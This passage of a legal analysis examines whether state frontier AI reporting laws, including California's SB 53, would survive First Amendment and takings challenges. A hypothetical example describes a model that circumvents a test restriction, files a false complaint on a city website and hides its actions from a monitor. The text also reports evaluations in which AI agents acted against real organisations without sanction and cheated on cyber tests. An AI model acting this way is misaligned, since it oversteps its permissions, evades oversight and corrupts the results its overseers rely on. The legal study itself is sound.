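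The state's best comparisons are the accident reports that companies already file. Federal rules require medical device makers to report adverse events related to their products to the Food and Drug Administration, which may publish the reports. In a 2005 opinion that Koh quoted, the First Circuit listed "accident reports by common carriers" (such as railroads and airlines) among thousands of routine regulations that need no extensive First Amendment analysis. An AI incident report serves much the same purpose, because the company is the first to learn that something has gone wrong and the regulator wants to stop it from happening again.

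The comparison is limited because neither court was deciding a challenge to device or accident reports, so these passages show what judges take for granted and are not holdings. Courts also give some weight to a practice's long use in First Amendment cases, and AI incident reports have existed for less than a year.

The reports also differ in what triggers them. A railroad rarely has any doubt about whether a train has derailed. A device maker must judge whether a patient's injury was related to its device, but that is a technical question about something that has already happened. Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident also concern past events, since they require actual harm. The fourth, which covers deceptive models, applies only if the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer therefore has to estimate future danger, which brings the report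 closer to the climate risk reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *Sanchez*.

Such an estimate is not obviously political or ideological, so it might avoid strict scrutiny under Oregon's approach. But Koh described the *NetChoice* reports as subjective opinions on a political issue, although Judge Smith had never called them "political". Bea complained that Koh did not explain why opinions about harm to children counted as political while opinions about drug prices did not. A court that found this distinction hard to make could classify opinions about catastrophic AI risk either way.

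The summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to California's emergency office would be harder to defend than the incident reports. They are also confidential, but they consist mostly of judgments and are due regularly, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They look much more like the *NetChoice* reports than like an accident report.

### A worked example

Suppose the hypothetical developer gives a model live internet access during an internal test but forbids it to submit anything to real websites. The model works around the restriction and files a false complaint on a city government's website. City staff discard the complaint as spam, and the developer discovers the incident weeks later.

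California's law may well not require a report of this incident. A false complaint that ends up as spam does not kill or injure anyone, so only the provision on deceptive models could apply, and it is doubtful that the incident meets all of its requirements. The provision requires that the model deceive its developer, but the complaint was addressed to the city. Working around a restriction could count as getting around a control, but a model can do that without deceiving anyone. Because this happened during a test, someone would also have to decide whether the developer had designed the test to provoke such behavior.

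The developer would then consider whether the incident involved catastrophic risk. It could reasonably say that a spam complaint has nothing to do with mass casualties. A critic could reasonably reply that a model that ignores a restriction on using real websites is harder to control than its developer believed, and that loss of control is one of the dangers the law addresses.

Suppose the developer then found in the logs that the model had hidden its actions from a monitor, and decided to report it. The table lists the items on California's form, with invented wording.

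| Item on the form | What the developer might write | Fact or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | "July 2026" | Fact |
| Whether it involved internal use | "Yes" or "No" | Fact, once the developer knows what counts as internal use |
| Short and plain description | "The model submitted a false complaint through a city website" | Fact; the model's logs could confirm it |
| Why it qualifies | "The model hid its actions to get past a control, which shows a materially higher risk of losing control of it" | Judgment |

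A court that followed *Sindel* would probably accept the requirements to give the date, describe the incident and say whether it involved internal use of the model. It would be more likely to object to the required explanation of why the incident qualifies, because that makes the developer apply the state's concept of catastrophic risk to its own model. California could reduce the problem as Oregon did, by accepting a very short answer. For example, a developer could write "The model concealed its actions from a monitor" without having to explain how that relates to catastrophic risk.

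If a court still objected to the explanation, it could strike that item alone. Koh noted that courts normally invalidate the unconstitutional part of a state law and leave the rest. But even a purely factual form would convey some of the developer's judgment, because filing it indicates that the developer thinks the incident meets the definition. Conveying that opinion seems a light burden when only a few officials will see it.

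### Trade secrets and the takings claim

An incident report or a safety framework may contain information competitors would want, such as how a developer monitors its models. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and a trade secret can be property. PhRMA based its other claim in *Stolfi* on this clause. It told the justices that publication makes a trade secret worthless, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026). On this theory, Oregon would owe compensation every time it published a trade secret in the public interest.

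All three Ninth Circuit judges rejected PhRMA's takings claim. Oregon had never used its power to publish a trade secret, although PhRMA counted more than 10,500 trade-secret claims by the end of 2023. Because PhRMA brought a facial challenge, it had to show that every possible publication would be an unconstitutional taking.

Koh applied the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which courts use when a regulation reduces the value of property without physically seizing it. The test has three factors, and none of them helped PhRMA:

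- **The owner's reasonable expectations when it invested.** Drugmakers work in a heavily regulated industry, and Oregon's trade secret law had allowed disclosure in the public interest since 1987.
- **The economic impact.** Publication might destroy some secrets, but the state could also publish only part of a set of data and leave most of its value intact.
- **The character of the government's action.** Oregon was not seizing anything physical, and it had to find that the public interest required disclosure before it published.

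A company can still sue over the publication of a particular secret, as the Oregon Attorney General concedes.

The Supreme Court's only decision on the taking of trade secrets, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), suggests how a takings suit by an AI developer might go. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides under three versions of a federal statute. The Court held that disclosure could be a taking only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute expressly guaranteed protection for trade secrets. Before 1972 the statute contained no such guarantee, and after 1978 it expressly allowed the agency to disclose health and safety data.

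California's frontier law exempts incident reports from public-records requests and requires a confidential channel for internal-use summaries. If the state later published trade secrets from those filings, a developer could argue that it was in the same position as Monsanto during the years when the law protected its data from disclosure. The state would have a stronger legal position if it changed the law first and published only what developers filed afterward.

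AI developers might also have stronger expectations of secrecy than drugmakers, because their industry has a much shorter history of regulation. PhRMA makes this point, but only to show how far the Ninth Circuit's reasoning has gone. It also argues that two other appeals courts have refused to treat heavy regulation as a surrender of property rights, one of them in a case about tobacco companies' trade secrets.

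For published documents, California mostly avoids the takings problem by letting developers redact their trade secrets. Unlike Oregon's law, its redaction clause has no exception that lets the state publish a secret in the public interest. A dispute could still arise if the attorney general thought a developer had redacted something that was not a trade secret.

Redaction does much less to answer First Amendment objections. Permission to delete a technical detail doesn't help a developer that objects to giving its opinion on catastrophic risk. Koh observed that PhRMA had cited no authority for considering confidentiality in the compelled speech analysis. Redaction mainly helps the state on the question of burden, where courts already want specifics. Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that Bernal refused to block the training-data law because xAI had not shown that it would implicate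 trade secrets.

*Full Value Advisors* gives the state some support for requiring an AI developer to explain each redaction, since the investment manager in that case also had to say why disclosure would hurt it. But the manager gave its explanation to the SEC in confidence, while the developer must put its own in the published document.

Oregon's experience also shows how much companies can withhold from the public under a redaction rule. By May 2020, drugmakers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. If AI developers redacted their system cards as freely, readers might learn little about the models. With a confidential incident report, the regulator can still read the details that a published version would leave out.

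## If a court applies a stricter test, can the state justify the reports?

Under intermediate scrutiny, a state could probably justify requiring reports of measurements and incidents if it gathers its evidence carefully. Under strict scrutiny, it probably could not justify requiring developers to publish risk assessments. Both predictions rest on analogy. States now have good evidence that AI models are becoming more dangerous, but much less evidence that requiring reports reduces the danger.

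### The interests a state could claim

Courts have often accepted informing consumers as a substantial interest. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit accepted Oregon's interest in narrowing the gap between what drugmakers and buyers know. But the state has to name a decision that the information could change. Curiosity alone isn't enough, because customers might be curious about anything, and any required disclosure would then serve a substantial interest.

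California's supporters tried to justify the state's training-data law, AB 2013. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) quotes the bill's author, who said customers could use the required summaries to compare systems or "put into place mitigation measures" for a system's shortcomings. The point about mitigation applies well to safety reports. A hospital that learns a model can take over a network unaided might refuse to give it access to patient records.

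In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit also accepted investor information as a substantial interest. It did not hold that the interest is compelling, which strict scrutiny requires. WilmerHale notes that the court only assumed this for Scope 3 emissions and still ruled against California.

Public safety is the strongest interest a state can assert in defending a frontier AI law. LASST cites *Rubin v. Coors Brewing Co.* (1995), in which the Supreme Court recognized a "significant interest in protecting the health, safety, and welfare" of citizens. But the government lost that case. To stop brewers from competing to sell stronger beer, federal law barred them from printing alcohol content on labels, yet it allowed them to advertise it in much of the country. The Court thought a law with such large gaps could not directly advance its purpose.

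A developer could make a similar argument against California's SB 53, which lets a company summarize a dangerous test result without giving the number. The law also doesn't require smaller developers to publish risk information. The state could answer that larger companies are most likely to build the most capable models, and that it is allowed to regulate them first.

Under strict scrutiny, most judges would probably accept that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk would help the state, even though developers might object to having to use the definition. But a law that serves a compelling interest can still fail if it is poorly tailored to that interest. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court treated preventing child sexual abuse as an interest of the highest importance but still struck down a law that barred sex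 offenders from social media, because it blocked too much lawful speech.

A state also can't simply rely on an interest that courts have recognized in another area of law. On October 29, 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (Tallman, 2026) upheld an injunction against a California law that protected workers who skipped their employers' meetings on politics or religion. California argued that the law protected a "captive audience". The panel replied that courts had relied on that idea only where the government was managing its own property or where a rule applied regardless of the speech's content.

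National security is an awkward interest for a state to claim because defense is mainly a federal responsibility. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law aimed at China's access to Americans' data and gave weight to Congress's judgment about the threat. California could not count on the same deference. It would have a stronger argument if it described a cyberattack as a danger to its hospitals and water systems.

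### Evidence that the danger is real

The Supreme Court's *NIFLA* decision requires the state to show a harm that is more than hypothetical, and strict scrutiny requires more than that. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California cited studies linking violent video games to aggression to defend its ban on selling them to minors. The Court found that the studies showed correlation, not causation, and it made the state bear the risk of uncertainty.

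A state's most striking evidence would come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the network with a security firm and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The table compares the Zero Energy results with the first success on an earlier network, The Last Ones, which the institute reported in the spring.

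| Model | Network | Complete takeovers | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | Not compared |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The evaluation company Irregular also found a sharp rise in tests that used real software and hardware. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

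A developer may find it harder to dispute its own findings. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as meeting its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and Constantin reports that the institute considered its own results consistent with that rating. OpenAI could hardly tell a judge that dangerous cyber capabilities are hypothetical. Another developer could say that its model is weaker, but that argument would help less in a facial challenge, because the court must consider every company the law covers.

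The state could also point to incidents. The AI Security Institute reports that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation covering seven models and 122 runs. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026.

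Evidence of criminal use is more recent. In September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the rise in software patches. On November 24, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). A state that defends its law in 2027 may therefore have much stronger evidence than the legislature had when it passed the law, though judges might still ask what the legislature knew at the time.

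### What a challenger could put in the record

A challenger would start with the conditions of the Zero Energy test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The British government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) included a similar caution about the institute's earlier results, calling them "controlled tests, not real-world use".

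A developer could also challenge the scores themselves. The AI Security Institute found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. A developer could use these findings to argue that the public would learn little from a required score without a long explanation, although the findings don't show that the models are harmless.

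The NCSC's warning also helps a challenger on causation. The agency attributed much of the rise to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegal resellers of access to AI models. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agency thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. A developer of an expensive closed model could therefore argue that other people's products caused the recorded harm.

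The state has a fairly good justification. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A report on today's closed model could therefore suggest what criminals will be able to run in about half a year. This forecast is uncertain, since the institute cautions that its finding does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability. Zero Energy followed much of the standard advice on good practice, but the models still got in.

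For biology, the best evidence against the state is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading AI models from mid-2025 without the safety filters that block dangerous requests.

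Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use.

So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect an effect. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the completion rate more often than it would detect one. The result is therefore weak evidence that frightening benchmark scores don't translate into danger, though a developer would present it as proof, and Hong and colleagues do conclude that there is a gap between computer-based tests and real usefulness.

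Other results in the trial favor the state. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a modest harm to performance and a large benefit.

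The trial tested novices using models that are now more than a year old, so it provides little evidence of how much current models could help a trained biologist. Under intermediate scrutiny, a judge could reasonably treat the biology risk as unproven but real enough to justify asking for information. Under *Brown*, the same uncertainty would count against the state. The cyber evidence is stronger, so a state would be wise to rely mainly on that.

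### Whether reporting reduces the danger

There is little direct evidence that mandatory reports reduce harm, because the frontier laws are too new for a useful before-and-after comparison. LASST's case for AB 2013 relies on what customers could do with the information rather than on a measured fall in harm. Its brief cites a 2026 study by Alexander Erlei and colleagues of how gaps in knowledge about AI affect markets, but only to show that buyers lack information. A state would still have to show that mandatory reports give buyers the information they lack.

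Evidence from other fields could help the state, as California's emissions studies did in *Sanchez*. Those studies suggest that a company that must publish an embarrassing number will try to lower it. The comparison with AI is uncertain because a factory can often burn less fuel without making a worse product, while a model's high cyberattack score may come from the same programming skill that customers pay for. Publishing the score might even encourage companies to compete to raise it.

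It seems more plausible that reports would help by warning defenders. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the institute sees the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. After two closed models made large gains in April 2026, the NCSC issued international warnings. It responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organizations. Capability results therefore reach people who could act on them, although this doesn't show how many organizations then improved their security.

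Both examples involve government tests, so a developer could argue that they show the value of government testing, not of compelled reports. SB 53 also weakens California's argument by letting developers omit the figures that defenders would need.

Reports on safeguards might also reduce harm by letting outsiders check that a protection exists. The Center for AI and Digital Policy makes this argument about biological and other weapons in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. It says that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse, and that without disclosure, nobody outside the company can tell whether a developer has done so. The AI Security Institute's work on open-weight protein models partly supports this. The Institute found that filtering the training data was effective, but that further training might undo the protection.

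The argument for incident reports depends more on common sense. In most of the summer's cases, the models reached real systems by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. A regulator that heard about the first case could have told the other developers to check for exposed credentials before their next test. But SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that the first developer might not have had to report its case.

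In *Stolfi*, common sense was enough to support part of Oregon's case under intermediate scrutiny, but it would probably not be enough under strict scrutiny. A court could also refuse to accept evidence about one kind of AI report as support for another, much as the emissions studies in *Sanchez* did not justify the Scope 3 reporting requirement.

### The alternatives a challenger would name

Intermediate scrutiny requires a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose, but the state doesn't have to choose the option least restrictive of speech. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that less restrictive options would not work as well.

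A developer would point out that the industry already publishes safety information voluntarily. LASST's brief lists recent model or system cards from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The state could reply that a company may stop publishing at any time and has the most reason to do so when a result is bad. To persuade a court under strict scrutiny, the state would probably need examples of companies that withheld or delayed important results.

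The state will want to cite the voluntary cards to show that the law is easy to follow, but the more complete those cards are, the less the law adds. The state's best response is to identify particular information that some developers leave out.

Zero Energy shows that a government can get better evidence from its own tests than from a company's summary of its work, and publishing the results would not compel the developer to say anything. The state could answer that such tests still depend on the developer. The institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released, with its safeguards off, and only OpenAI could have supplied it. A state would also need expert staff, months of preparation and secure facilities. The institute's incident shows that government testing can also endanger outsiders.

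This reply is persuasive for closed models before release but weaker for open-weight models, which a state can download and test without permission. It also gives no reason why California couldn't rely on results the British institute has already published, at least for the models the institute covers.

California could regulate conduct by requiring particular safeguards, setting security standards for model weights, or forbidding the release of models above some threshold. The court in *Sanchez* likewise pointed to direct regulation of emissions. California could also spend money to protect hospitals and utilities.

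The First Amendment test concerns the burden on speech, not the total burden on business. LASST calls disclosure "the lightest touch mode of regulation", and most companies would presumably rather write a report than face a ban on release, but a ban could cost a developer billions of dollars without compelling it to speak. The state would do better to argue that it can't write sensible conduct rules until it knows what the models do and which safeguards work.

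A developer that claims its models' output is protected speech would weaken its own argument for conduct rules, because a ban on releasing a model would then restrict far more speech than a short report compels. The developer could still propose security standards for model weights, which would not control the model's output.

A requirement to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk would probably fail strict scrutiny because the state has so many alternatives. The state has a better case for requiring incident reports, since government tests can't reveal that a model escaped its controls inside a company, and the company has obvious reasons not to volunteer that information. The Supreme Court occasionally upholds a law under strict scrutiny. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), it upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, and said that a state need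 not address every aspect of a problem at once.

### Burden and cost

In First Amendment cases, a burden means more than the cost of compliance. LASST relies on *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), where the Supreme Court was concerned that an unduly burdensome disclosure rule might chill protected speech. A developer would therefore have to explain what it would stop saying because of the law, as well as what the paperwork costs. In its decision on cigarette warnings, the Fifth Circuit also weighed the burden against the benefits, so weak evidence of benefit could hurt the state again.

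AB 2013 seems to require little paperwork. LASST cites pages 10 and 11 of xAI's frontier AI framework for the company's training-data disclosure, so complying took two pages at most. LASST adds that xAI never specified the burden. The Knight Institute also saw no sign of an undue burden on xAI's speech.

A summary of catastrophic risk assessments would take more work than a list of data sources, because staff have to check technical claims and decide what to redact. The underlying tests can also be expensive to prepare. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on the Zero Energy test cost only $168 in model usage, but the test's network took five months to build. A state could argue that SB 53 does not cause most of that expense, since it doesn't require any particular test. The developers that must publish risk summaries are all large companies, so drafting costs alone are unlikely to decide a case.

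Existing system cards help the state show that developers can afford to write such reports. They are weaker evidence that the law places little burden on speech, because a company that publishes by choice can cut a sentence it dislikes or drop a subject, and a mandate takes away part of that freedom. The size of the burden depends on how much the law makes the company add to what it would have published anyway.

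If a developer has written a report for European regulators and can reuse it in California, its drafting costs fall. But European law required that report, so it doesn't show that the developer would have chosen to make the same statement to the American public.

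## Which report designs are most likely to survive?

A state has the best chance of defending a law that requires developers to report facts about incidents and tests to an agency, and the worst chance of defending one that requires them to publish their opinion of how dangerous a model is. No court has ruled on any of these designs for frontier AI, so the ranking below is a forecast. It assumes a developer sues in the Ninth Circuit over a model it sells.

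| Rank | Design | Closest precedent | Main weakness | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incident facts filed with an agency in confidence | *Sindel*, on a tax form for cash payments | The Supreme Court could decide to treat filings like public statements | Little beyond anonymized yearly totals |
| 2 | Test results and methods filed with an agency in confidence | *Full Value Advisors*, on investment holdings | Buyers never see the filing, so it may not count as commercial speech | Nothing, unless the agency acts on what it reads |
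| 3 | The same test facts, published by the agency | *Stolfi*, on drug prices | The Supreme Court may review *Stolfi*; publication can expose trade secrets | Results and test conditions, minus redactions |
| 4 | The same test facts, published by the developer | Judge Bernal's order on AI training data | The agency could have published the facts instead | Results, conditions and the developer's explanation |
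| 5 | The developer's existing safety framework, published by the developer | A remark in *X Corp.* about existing policies | A framework contains reasons and opinions as well as rules | What the developer promises to do |
| 6 | A published risk assessment in the developer's own terms | The SB 261 climate reports in *Sanchez* | It compels an opinion on a contested subject | How dangerous the developer says the model is |
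| 7 | A published risk assessment in categories the state defines | *NetChoice*, on risks to children | It also makes the developer adopt the state's framing | Opinions that readers can compare, at least in form |

The three designs that rely on an agency would probably survive. A requirement that developers publish test facts or an existing framework has somewhat better than even odds of surviving, and both kinds of published risk assessment would probably fail. California's SB 53 could fall into more than one row, because a developer can fill its required risk summary with test facts, opinions or both.

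### Reasons for the order

Incident facts come first mainly because the state can't get them from its own tests. But even a confidential filing can violate the First Amendment. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities file their major donors' names with the attorney general. Koh points out that the case concerned freedom of association, not compelled speech. But the Court counted it against California that the state had collected the forms in bulk and hardly used them in investigations. An incident form should therefore leave out customers' names where it can, and the agency should be able to show that it uses what it collects.

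Test results rank below incident facts because a state could run some of the tests itself, and a judge may ask why it doesn't. Confidential filing ranks only slightly above agency publication. Agency publication has firmer precedent in the Ninth Circuit, where *Stolfi* upheld a law under which the agency publishes most of what it receives about products on the market, so a cautious drafter in California might reverse the two. Confidential filing ranks higher here because it gives a challenger less to complain about. Morgan, who opposes Oregon's law, writes that its disclosure regime "works the same harm as corporate espionage". That objection is much weaker if competitors never see the report.

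Agency publication is easier to defend than publication by the developer. In *Village of Schaumburg v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a village's limits on charitable solicitation and pointed to a milder option, the public financial reports that charities already filed with Illinois. The glyphosate warning failed intermediate scrutiny for a similar reason. According to the court's summary, reproduced in Hall Approved's *Nawg v. Rob Bonta*, California had "less burdensome ways to convey its message" than making companies convey it. A developer could similarly argue that it should not have to post a score that the agency could post just as easily.

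The state's best answer is Judge Bernal's refusal to block California's training-data law, which requires developers to post summaries on their own websites. The emissions ruling in *Sanchez* also helps, although it concerns reports that companies submit to a state regulator. The Supreme Court has shown little urgency about changing the rules on factual disclosures. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that it recently declined to do so in litigation over graphic cigarette warnings.

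A duty to post an existing framework ranks slightly lower because it rests on a remark in *X Corp.*, not a holding. Sokhansanj and Arnold read the case as suggesting that a state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. The safest version would require a developer to publish whatever policy it already has. Each heading the state adds, such as the ten in SB 53, may make the company write something it would otherwise omit.

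Letting a developer write its risk assessment in its own terms removes the objection to the state's framing, but the court in *Sanchez* also objected to making companies give value-laden judgments. Even a requirement to disclose a fact can fail in court if the state prescribes the wording. Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment* reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked New Mexico from requiring a label on products intentionally made with PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, even though whether a manufacturer added PFAS to a product is a plainly factual question.

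### The safest designs may tell the public least

The two top-ranked designs mostly inform officials. The public has to trust those officials to understand the reports and act on them, and outside researchers can't check whether they have. A hospital deciding whether to connect a model to its patient records can't use an incident report filed only with a state office.

A state that keeps reports confidential also loses one of its better legal arguments. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of the brief that civil society groups filed in the training-data case, lists correcting "severe information asymmetries" among California's interests, along with protecting consumers, public health, children and privacy. Buyers learn nothing from a report they never see, so the state would have to rely on public safety instead and explain what the agency will do with the information.

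Agency publication is a reasonable compromise because it separates facts from opinions. A developer might report that its model succeeded in six of ten attempts, and the agency could add, in its own name, that it finds the result alarming. The First Amendment's limits on compelled speech don't stop a government from stating its own views. This design works only if the agency employs people who can interpret the tests, and it still leaves out the judgment of the people who know the model best.

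That loss may be smaller than it sounds. A company that must publish an opinion, and faces a penalty if the opinion misleads anyone, has a strong incentive to write something bland. A compelled judgment that "the risk remains acceptable" could give readers less information than the test logs would. But a candid assessment, if a state could get one, would be more useful than either.

### Audits, government tests and other substitutes

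A state can also learn about a model, or discipline what a company says about it, without compelling the developer's opinion.

In an independent audit, an auditor makes the judgment instead of the developer. Requiring a developer to hire an auditor and open its records mostly regulates conduct. Illinois also makes the developer publish the auditor's report, including any criticism. The state could avoid much of the resulting compelled-speech problem by having the auditor send the report to the agency, which would then publish it. The auditor should also answer questions with checkable answers, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its framework, because asking whether the developer's view of the risk is reasonable would revive the dispute about opinion.

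A developer might still object to paying for criticism of itself. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make a mushroom grower pay for the industry's generic advertising. The comparison is weak because an auditor's fee pays for an inspection rather than advertising. A state that wanted to avoid the comparison could run the tests itself and charge developers for them. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Court let the government make cattle producers pay for beef advertising because the message was the government's own.

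Government testing raises the fewest compelled-speech problems, since the state reports its own findings. It also resembles the state-generated estimates that, according to Morrison Foerster, the Ninth Circuit considered less burdensome than Scope 3 reports. But a state that demands access to an unreleased model could face claims that it has taken a trade secret or carried out an unreasonable search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker when police demand their guest records. A testing law should probably give developers a similar chance.

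A ban on false statements applies only to what a company has chosen to say. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and in *Riley* the Court named enforcement of antifraud laws as an alternative to compelled disclosure. The state has less power to ban false statements outside commercial speech. The Court struck down a federal ban on lying about military medals in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), and a broad ban on false claims about AI risk could be unconstitutional under that decision if it covered political debate.

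Opinions need separate treatment because a sincere forecast can turn out wrong without having been a false statement. Securities law offers a workable rule. Under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. A developer could similarly mislead readers by calling its model safe without disclosing that it tested the model for only one afternoon.

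A state could also require evidence for claims that a developer makes voluntarily. Utah required fundraising consultants to file a "statement of the factual basis" for the revenue they projected for a charity. As Koh recounts, the Tenth Circuit upheld the state's registration and disclosure rules under intermediate scrutiny, even though they affected charitable appeals, which the First Amendment fully protects. A similar rule might require a developer that publishes a low estimate of catastrophic risk to file the tests and assumptions behind it. A developer could avoid this rule, and any ban on false statements, by publishing nothing.

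Contracts give a state more freedom because nobody has to sell to it. California could require any company that supplies its agencies with a frontier model to provide the model's test results. Recent cases about Medicare drug prices suggest that courts will tolerate considerable pressure on companies to accept such terms. Drugmakers argued that a federal price negotiation program compelled their speech, partly through the agreements they had to sign. The Second Circuit rejected Boehringer Ingelheim's compelled-speech and unconstitutional-conditions claims because participation was voluntary, according to the National Law Review. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Denies Cert to Pharma Industry Challenges to IRA’s Negotiation Program* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit found only an incidental effect on speech, and that the Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeals. One of them, Janssen,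 had said that refusing to sell its drug Xarelto at the government's price could cost it nearly $600 million a day in taxes.

The Court's refusal to hear those appeals is not an endorsement of the rulings. The unconstitutional conditions doctrine also limits contract conditions, because a government may not use a benefit to make people give up a right that it could not take from them directly. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad have a policy opposing prostitution. A government may attach conditions that define what its money is for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the program.

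A contract that requires test results for the model the state is buying should fall on the permitted side of that line, but one that makes a supplier declare that AI threatens human survival almost certainly would not. A demand for results on every model the company owns is harder to classify because the state isn't buying the others, although it might argue that the results show how careful its supplier is. Contract terms apply only to companies that want the state's business.

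### Redrafting a risky provision

Suppose a legislature begins with this provision:

> Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer shall publish its judgment of how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe and rate that risk as low, moderate or high.

The design least likely to survive requires the developer to make forecasts, give an opinion on a disputed subject, and use the state's rating scale. A court that followed *Sanchez* would probably apply strict scrutiny.

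The most important change is to ask for test facts:

> Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer shall publish the results of every test it has completed of whether the model can take control of a computer network without human help. The developer shall state the number of attempts and successes, the time and tools available to the model, and whether safeguards were active.

This removes the objection that the law compels an opinion. The hypothetical developer can comply by writing that its model succeeded in six of ten attempts under stated conditions. The new text also drops the word "catastrophe", so the developer no longer has to put an accurate number under a heading that implies disaster. The duty covers only completed tests, so it doesn't require anyone to run one, though it may discourage some companies from testing.

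A developer could still complain that a bare number misleads readers or carries the state's message. The legislature can answer by leaving the wording to the developer:

> The developer may use its own words and add any explanation, including why it thinks a result overstates or understates the danger. Nothing in this section requires the developer to call a model safe or dangerous.

The brief that S.T.O.P. summarizes similarly points out that the training-data law leaves xAI free to add context. In *Environmental Defense Center v. EPA* (2003), the Ninth Circuit upheld a federal rule that required storm sewer operators to educate the public about the hazards of improper waste disposal. It held that the rule did not force them to spread an ideological message. The operators were municipalities, so a private company could try to distinguish the case.

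Some legislators will still want to know what the developer thinks of the overall risk. The bill can send that judgment to an agency:

> If the developer has written an assessment of the risk that the model will cause mass casualties, it shall send a copy to the department. The department shall keep the copy confidential.

The developer no longer has to defend its opinion in public. It also doesn't have to form one for the state, because the duty covers only existing documents. This duty is still the riskiest part of the redraft, because the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to confidential reports in *NetChoice*. The state would stress that those businesses had to write new assessments to answer its questions, whereas a developer here only hands over its own work. A more cautious legislature would have developers file the test facts with the department too, and let the department publish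 them.

The bill then needs protection for secrets:

> The developer may withhold a trade secret, or a detail that would help someone attack a computer system, if it tells the department what kind of information it has withheld and why. This section applies only to models released after it takes effect.

The redraft's redaction rule, like SB 53's, weakens a takings claim. It also weakens the objection that publication would help attackers. Sokhansanj notes that AB 2013 covers models released before its enactment, which could strengthen xAI's argument that it reasonably expected secrecy. The last sentence of the redraft avoids that problem. Unlike SB 53, the redraft has developers explain each redaction to the agency, as in the investment manager's case, so they don't have to justify themselves in public.

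Finally, the legislature should say why it wants the information:

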